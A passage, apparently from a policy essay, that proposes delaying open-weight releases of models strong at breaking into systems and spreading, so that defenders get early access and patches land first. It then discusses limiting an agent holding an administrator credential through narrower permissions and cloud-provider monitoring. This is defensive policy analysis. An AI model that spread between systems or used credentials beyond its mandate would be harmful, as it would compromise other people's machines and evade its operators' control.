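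The best way to combine the two approaches is through the timing of releases. A developer could have each new model tested for its ability to break into systems and spread, give defenders early access to the models that do well, and publish the weights once fixes have reached users. Defenders already get some of this time by accident, because open models have trailed closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months. A deliberate delay could lengthen that period for the few models that need it without holding up the rest. The delay wouldn't help if software makers left flaws unfixed, and it would depend on Chinese developers agreeing to wait.

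Restricting the release of model weights comes too late for an operator who already has the weights on disk and whose agent has an administrator credential. Narrower permissions and monitoring by the cloud provider can still limit what the agent does in the account. Restricting the release of later models would mainly protect other people's machines.
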